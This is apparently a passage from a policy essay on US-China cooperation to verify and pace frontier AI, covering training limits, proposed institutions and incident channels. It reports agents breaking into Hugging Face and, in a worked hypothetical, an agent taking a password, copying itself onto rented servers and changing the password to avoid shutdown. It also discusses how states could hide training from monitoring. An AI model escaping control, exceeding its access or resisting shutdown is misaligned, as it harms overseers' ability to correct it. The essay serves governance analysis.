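Smaller violations would be harder to catch. If the power readings are accurate only to within 5 percent, the country could hide 0.5 million chip-days at this data centre. With four centres of the same size, it could hide 2 million, enough to double a training run already at the limit, provided it could combine the work across sites. A hidden data centre with 20,000 unregistered chips could do the same amount of computing in 100 days, and none of the checks in the table would detect it.

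The limit would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of capability each year, a model that takes 2 million chip-days today would take 250,000 in three years. Baker and colleagues therefore expect verification only to delay dangerous capabilities, giving defences time to improve. A limit on training would not cover a country's use of finished models to do AI research, because that would count as running models, not training them. The agreement could cover that work too, but inspectors would then have to look more closely at how the country uses its AI.

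When a reading looks wrong, inspectors would need a way to respond without declaring a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then a focused investigation, and perhaps a temporary halt at the data centre.

### The campaign to pace the frontier

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for tools of this kind. On 28 July employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported that senior executives were among those who signed. By 2 August 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

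The signatories of the statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* want the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would make a deliberate slowdown possible if AI's automated development of AI required one. They are not asking anyone to slow down yet. They explain that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

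Dario Amodei, who also signed, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing much faster since about that summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed what a group of misbehaving agents can do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

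Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

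*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Elon Musk had endorsed the essay and that Sam Altman had told his staff OpenAI was considering a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then, outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

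The first step largely avoids the conflict between inspection and secrecy. An American company can give an American evaluator deep access because contracts and courts protect its secrets, but it could hardly give a Chinese inspector the same access. It would also be hard to persuade China to accept Amodei's terms, because he wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety, and he expects pacing to preserve the American lead.

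Critics at home suspect that the leading companies would benefit most. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unregulated commercial race is dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

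This suspicion is more justified for some rules than for others. A common ceiling on capability hurts the leader most, because its rivals can catch up while it waits. A common speed limit keeps everyone in the same order, which suits whoever is ahead. Audits and evaluators also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, unless the rules exempt it. Amodei wants governments to require outside evaluators at every leading company, so he is not asking only for self-regulation. But his proposal for speed limits deserves more attention from critics than his proposal for evaluators, which would constrain Anthropic too.

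### What would show that verification works

Harack and colleagues estimate how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, both at the time of their July 2025 study and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling AI resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
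| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on work in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI falls in the last row, where verification is hardest. A limit on training runs falls in the row above, which is more encouraging, but five years is much longer than the 6 to 12 months that worry Amodei. Funding has also been small. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on devices that would monitor AI chips, which is roughly the price of 140 such chips.

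Export controls could provide practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that American officials could use the same tools to track where exported chips go and who uses them, and learn which tools might work for a wider agreement. This would test the tools against real attempts at evasion. But a buyer accepts inspection in order to get the chips, and neither superpower would have that leverage over the other.

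A harder trial would give skilled attackers, perhaps from an intelligence agency, a working data centre and ask them to hide a forbidden training run in it. Inspectors would try to find out whether and when the attackers had cheated, without being told either in advance. Another team would pose as dishonest inspectors and try to steal the model. The organisers would publish how often the inspectors caught the cheating, how often they raised a false alarm and how much secret information leaked. The trial would need many rounds. Even if inspectors caught 20 out of 20 hidden runs, the organisers could claim with 95 percent confidence only that inspectors catch at least 86 percent of the runs those attackers hide.

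The United States and China could then repeat the exercise together with an old model that neither minds losing. Bucknall's group considers verification research fairly safe for rivals to share, so this is a realistic request. Each side would bring its own computers, guards and attackers to the shared facility. If experts from both sides believed the results, their governments could try the same procedure on a current model. A side that found a way to cheat or steal would have a reason to keep it secret for later use, so the organisers should pay well for every flaw reported.

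## Institutional designs for cooperation between rivals

Even a testing facility that both sides trusted would need someone to pay for it, hire its staff and decide what follows a failed test. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that governments settle such matters according to the problem they want to solve, which is why some international bodies have judges or inspectors while others are little more than regular meetings. This theory is a useful check on proposals for AI, because several of them start from a famous institution and look for a problem it might fit.

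### Fitting the institution to the problem

In some kinds of cooperation, neither side is tempted to cheat. For example, the United States and China might each draft a scale for rating the severity of AI accidents, but their warnings would be useful only if both used the same one.

| Choosing a scale | China uses the American scale | China uses the Chinese scale |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses the American scale** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
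| **US uses the Chinese scale** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each government prefers its own scale, but once both have adopted the same one, neither gains by switching. They therefore need a shared standard, and perhaps an office to update it, but not inspectors. The hard part is agreeing on a scale, which Koremenos and colleagues call a distribution problem. Negotiating a second subject at the same time can help, because the two sides could adopt one country's scale and the other's reporting form.

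A limit on training is harder to sustain, because each side may do better by breaking it. Koremenos and colleagues measure this temptation by how much a state must value the future to prefer keeping the agreement. Let *d* be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint pays 3 a round, cheating on a rival who holds back pays 4, and joint racing pays 2. Suppose that a state races forever once it discovers cheating. Lasting restraint is then worth 3/(1 − *d*), and cheating that goes unnoticed for *n* rounds is worth (4 − 2*d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*). Restraint is therefore worth at least as much as cheating when *d*ⁿ is one-half or more. The table gives the lowest *d* at which an agreement can hold.

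| Payoff from cheating | Rival notices after one round | Rival notices after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Monitoring shortens the time before a rival notices defection, and penalties reduce the prize for defecting. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest would put that prize far above 10 and expect few rounds afterwards. Koremenos and colleagues assume that future gains are large enough to support cooperation, so their theory is of little use to anyone who rejects that assumption.

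How a government should handle uncertainty depends on what it doesn't know. If it cannot see what its rival is doing, a central body can collect that information. If it doubts its rival's intentions, it can set demanding conditions for membership, which a state that plans to cheat has less reason to meet. The World Trade Organization, for example, makes applicants change their trade rules before they join. Membership of China's WAICO requires little, so by the same reasoning it reveals little about a country's intentions. If nobody knows how the technology will develop, the terms have to be flexible, or cautious governments will refuse to sign.

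These remedies can conflict, because a small membership makes cheating easier to control while a larger one makes each state less anxious about any single rival's gains. An agreement on frontier AI raises concerns about both cheating and rivals' gains. Koremenos and colleagues suggest keeping the membership small in such cases and bargaining over more subjects at once.

"The Rational Design of International Institutions" calls its 16 claims "conjectures" because they were not derived formally. It also sets out to explain institutions that states chose to create. The theory is therefore better at showing that a design is wrong for its purpose than at predicting whether governments will accept a suitable one.

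### Six proposed bodies

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) grouped earlier AI proposals under four functions and asked how well the institutions behind them fit the technology. The table compares six designs now under discussion. Some entries, especially those on funding, describe the most likely arrangement because few proposals are that detailed.

| Design | Members | Powers | Who pays | What rivals reveal |
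|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Two governments, perhaps more later | Passes on warnings | Each side pays its own staff | Accidents and the weaknesses behind them |
| Scientific assessment | Open to all countries | Publishes findings | The UN, a host government or foundations | Mostly published research |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Countries with competent testing bodies | Accepts or rejects another country's results | Developers and national institutes | Test methods and some results |
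| Access club | Countries that meet its safety rules | Certifies members and denies technology to outsiders | Members | Their rules and how well they enforce them |
| Inspectorate | Every country able to train frontier models | Visits sites and reports violations | Members, according to their means | Chips, data centres and some training records |
| Joint laboratory | Countries that contribute money and staff | Does research | Members, according to their means | Research methods and whatever the laboratory discovers |

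Washington and Beijing have announced their own incident channel. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, recommends similar links between decision-makers and suggests that a UN technology office draft procedures for accidents that cross borders. The main objection is that a government is least likely to use such a channel when an accident embarrasses it most. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, states agreed to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Such accidents are hard to conceal because foreign instruments can detect the radiation, as Swedish monitors did before Moscow acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster. An AI accident inside one company's computers, however, may leave nothing for outsiders to detect.

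A scientific body that produces joint assessments could bring rival governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which inspections cannot do. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment considered who might host a report on the risks of advanced AI. It named the network of safety institutes, whose future was uncertain, the OECD, which is somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council, which is less politically contentious but has weaker funding. It thought the report could be slower and less independent if the UN produced both it and a broader one. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel has since produced its first report, which informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026. The strongest objection is that governments can ignore a report they dislike, and the United States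 voted against the panel's membership before the panel had published anything.

Under mutual recognition, each country would test models at home and accept the other's results. AIxGEO's idea of functional equivalence could provide the legal basis, and the Bennett School (2026) expects it to give countries much more room to cooperate. But someone has to judge whether two countries' tests are equivalent. The United States and the European Union accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but American regulators first assessed the inspectors of every EU country, finishing in 2019. Washington and Beijing would likewise have to let each other's experts examine their testing institutes.

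They would also have to agree on what to measure. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* recommends that the United States seek international coordination on tests for uses that affect security, but warns that states may hide systems that perform badly, or decline to take part to avoid revealing their capabilities. The choice of tests could also become a contest for influence. The Carnegie Endowment points to increasingly contentious elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose work includes internet regulation. Mutual recognition therefore looks most suitable for ordinary commercial products, where both sides want to sell and test results reveal little.

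An access club would give countries a reason to accept safety rules. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Members could refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and deny those countries chips. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, because it offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. A club works only if access is worth more to a country than avoiding the rules. That is probably true of many middle powers, but China has ordered few of the American chips it is already allowed to buy. A club without China would become another part of the competition. If China joined to get chips, it would be trading safety commitments for technology, which Sheehan opposes.

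The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like it. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, considers nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy for AI. The IAEA is also a poor model for an agreement between the United States and China, though a good one for monitoring third countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's inspections, but the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, open only the sites they choose. Washington and Moscow sent their own inspectors to check each other's missiles.

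Wilkinson and colleagues add that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, and that Washington sees no reason to bind its companies internationally when it can regulate them at home. Inspectors at a jointly guarded facility could receive a short answer without receiving the weights, which weakens the first objection, but the second is harder to answer. Koremenos and colleagues also expect states that contribute most to an institution to demand the most control over it, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did. The United States and China would surely want vetoes over an AI inspectorate, which would let either block a finding against itself.

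Even so, a weak inspectorate might help. Koremenos and colleagues cite research by Eric Posner suggesting that a court too incompetent to tell who broke an agreement can still make both sides more careful, because each loses reputation when the agreement collapses. They also describe how the World Trade Organization's judges decide whether a country broke the rules, after which the injured country retaliates within set limits. An AI body that could authorise a limited response, such as a six-month suspension of data-sharing, would give governments an option between ignoring a small violation and returning to a full race.

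Proposals for a joint laboratory usually cite CERN, the European particle physics centre, whose members pay according to their national income. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed a multilateral research institute with its own laboratory, based at an established academic institution. Coral prefers the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA, as a model. It is a more encouraging precedent for rivals because the United States and China both took part, though China's share was only about 1 percent. Laboratories in each country did part of the work and published their results quickly, so the project didn't need a shared campus.

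Rapid publication is also the main difficulty. Publishing a genome sequence helped everyone and threatened no one, but publishing a method that makes frontier models more reliable may help a rival's army. A joint laboratory would spread capabilities to rivals if it worked on such methods, and would do little to change the race if it avoided them. War can also end scientific cooperation, as when CERN ended its agreement with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine. The best use of a joint laboratory seems to be a small one that develops verification tools, since both sides would need to trust the tools and neither would gain much by having them alone.

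### What helps an agreement last

Writers on AI often recommend a narrow agreement kept separate from trade. Koremenos and colleagues give a reason to link issues instead when the temptation to cheat is strong: a state has more to lose if one violation also ends cooperation on something else. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma comes with a trade deal worth 1 a round to each side, and cheating on AI ends the deal from the next round. The lowest *d* at which restraint can hold then falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

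But linked agreements can also fail together. If an AI agreement and a trade deal each have a 10 percent chance of collapsing in any year, for unrelated reasons, each has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years on its own. If the failure of one ends the other, that chance falls to 35 percent. States have little temptation to cheat on a notification channel, so linking it to tariffs would add this risk for almost no benefit. A cap on frontier models might need the link. Sheehan's rule against trading safety for chips is sound advice for the modest exchanges he proposes, but it could rule out the only terms on which China would accept a cap.

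Small reciprocal steps reduce what either side can gain by cheating. Suppose a government gains 3 from receiving a batch of accident reports and loses 1 by handing one over. If the two sides exchange ten batches at once, a government that withholds its own gains 30 instead of 20. If they exchange one batch at a time, a government that withholds a batch avoids a loss of 1 but gives up all the later exchanges, each worth a net 2. A government would still gain by cheating at the final step, so the series should have no fixed end. This method suits information that governments can divide into batches and works less well for a single large secret.

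Scheduled reviews let governments sign without committing themselves forever to terms that may turn out badly. Koremenos and colleagues note that commodity agreements typically last five to seven years before their members must renegotiate them. The Antarctic Treaty required unanimity for changes during its first thirty years. After that, when members had more experience of its effects, any one of them could press for renegotiation. AI would need much shorter periods, because a training limit set in chip-days becomes less restrictive as methods improve. But reviews should not be so frequent that they respond to chance, temporary leads. If one new model briefly puts a country ahead, its rival will demand better terms when waiting a few months might have removed the complaint. Reviews are also easier for two governments than for forty, which is an advantage of a bilateral agreement.

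An escape clause lets a member set aside a rule in special circumstances without leaving. Using it must carry some disadvantage, or governments will use it whenever the rule is inconvenient. For example, a government could delay an accident report for thirty days on grounds of national security, but only if it immediately told the other side that it was doing so. Because the rival would then know that something had happened, a government would be less likely to invoke the clause over a trivial matter.

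States are more willing to join an agreement if they can withdraw from it, and a notice period protects the other side when they do. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, during which both countries remained bound. In an AI agreement, inspections should continue until the last day of the notice period, so that a country could not reveal a finished project on the day it leaves. Six months is a long time at the current pace of AI development, and either government might insist on a shorter period.

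Technical staff who stay through changes of government can keep an agreement working while political leaders quarrel, as the smallpox programme's experts did. But they are hard to recruit on public budgets. Chatham House reports that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, less than a major private laboratory spends in a week. An institution could protect its staff with long contracts and a budget set several years ahead. It would also need both governments to let them keep talking to each other, and contracts can't guarantee that.

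### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing a software agent. The agent finds the password to a cloud-computing account and starts copies of itself on rented servers in Ohio. Six hours later, an engineer notices the bill. The company shuts down the original agent but cannot stop the copies, because the agent has changed the password.

Managers at an AI company may hope to fix a problem before anyone hears about it. An agreement between governments does not bind companies directly, so it should require each country to pass a law that sets a reporting deadline and treats companies that report early more leniently. Without such a law, even the best channel between Beijing and Washington could go unused for days because the company has not told its government about the problem.

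On Saturday morning an official in Beijing has to decide whether the accident is serious enough to report. The agent has not damaged anything yet. If the reporting threshold is based on deaths or financial losses, the official can truthfully conclude that the accident falls below it. A threshold based on the event itself, such as a model running outside its operator's control on someone else's computers, would require an alert while there was still time to act. The official also needs the authority to send the alert without waiting for a minister's approval.

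The Americans can find the copies only if the alert identifies the accounts and describes the agent's traffic. Some of that information could reveal how the model works. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand which details an alert contains, so that nobody has to decide during an emergency how much to reveal.

American officials must then get the cloud company to close the right accounts. They may have few options between a polite request and a drastic shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have emergency powers ready, including temporary restrictions that take effect under predefined conditions and remain subject to the courts. They also want developers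 to build in circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it produces certain dangerous outputs, and switches that stop it altogether. Wagman's pact of shared warning signs and enforceable brakes depends on both governments having such tools at home.

After the agent is contained, Beijing will want confirmation that the copies are gone, and Washington will want to know how they got out. If an American politician calls the accident an attack, Chinese officials will hesitate before sending another alert. That would be less likely if experts from both sides agreed on a short technical account before either government commented.

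The alert has gone through six steps: noticing the accident, reporting it to the government, judging its seriousness, sending a usable message, stopping the copies and closing the case without a quarrel. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, all six succeed only 53 percent of the time. The first three take place inside China, where a joint institution would probably have no staff. Concentrating on the hotline would improve the part of the sequence that is probably easiest to get right.

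### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better designs can overcome the present deadlock, in which the United States and China put national advantage first, middle powers want access to the technology, and private companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when an AI crisis makes inaction unacceptable. A crisis concentrates attention and lets leaders override people who could normally block a decision, but only for a short time.

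They compare three earlier crises. The table summarises what they found.

| Crisis | Who suffered | Agreement about the cause | Who was ready to respond | Lasting international result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | All the major economies at once | Experts understood how the trouble spread | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Tougher rules on bank capital and a new Financial Stability Board |
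| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Victims at random, in about 100 countries | A known software flaw | National cyber agencies and private firms | Little beyond clearer norms |
| COVID-19 | Every country, though governments blamed one another | Disputed | The World Health Organization, without powers of enforcement | Little binding |

They conclude from these cases that reform is most likely when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on all the major powers, people respect the experts in the field, and institutions to coordinate a response already exist. Even the Financial Stability Board was a strengthened version of an earlier forum. In the WannaCry attack, by contrast, no international body had authority over the problem, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a domain name. Britain reformed its own response to cyberattacks afterwards, but no comparable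 international reform followed.

Three cases can suggest what helps, but they can't show how often crises lead to reform. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that climate change has so far produced commitments too weak for the problem. The conditions they identify also give some reason for pessimism about AI. A serious accident would probably begin with one company in one country, so its rival could blame that country. The cause might stay uncertain for months, since even developers often cannot explain why a model acted as it did. Such a crisis would resemble COVID-19 more than the crash of 2008. It could also make the race worse if leaders saw the other side's AI as the danger and decided to strengthen their own.

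The argument also assumes that governments could still act after a disaster. That is reasonable if a banking system freezes or a power grid fails. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a disaster ends the game for both players, so anyone who thinks AI could cause such a disaster can't rely on learning from it. A smaller accident that frightened both governments would be far more useful, but nobody can ensure that it happens first.

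The channel of September 2026 shows that some cooperation can happen without a catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow fields, so this doesn't refute their claim, which is about binding limits. Neither government has come close to accepting such limits.

They want governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready, because leaders in an emergency have no time to negotiate from scratch. One of their examples is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which restricts a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. A full American-led draft existed years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, states adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents. States could move that quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject in 1985.

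A useful draft agreement would settle its purpose, the main duties and how members will check compliance, while including parts that governments can add or remove to suit the crisis. It should rely on existing bodies where possible. Countries can help write it without promising to sign it, which makes the work easier to begin. Who takes part also matters, because poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little influence on the rules that followed. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that states without a plan will have to accept someone else's.

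Their own plan has a gap of this kind. It would base rapid-response teams in the network of safety institutes and begin with allied countries, which already trust one another and share intelligence. China was not among the network's founders. The teams might respond well to an accident in California, but after one in Hangzhou they would have to ask for access from people they had never worked with. A few Chinese and American specialists who had practised together on a simulated accident might be more useful then than a larger team of allies.

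*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, December 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the United States and China on board. Krasodomski also co-wrote the March paper, which held that better-designed summits could not resolve the deadlock. By that reasoning, a signed and binding Manchester Compact in 2027 would be a surprise. The summit could still produce a good draft that specifies who must report an accident, how soon and to whom. Even if Washington and Beijing decline to sign it in 2027, they could use it after the next serious accident.
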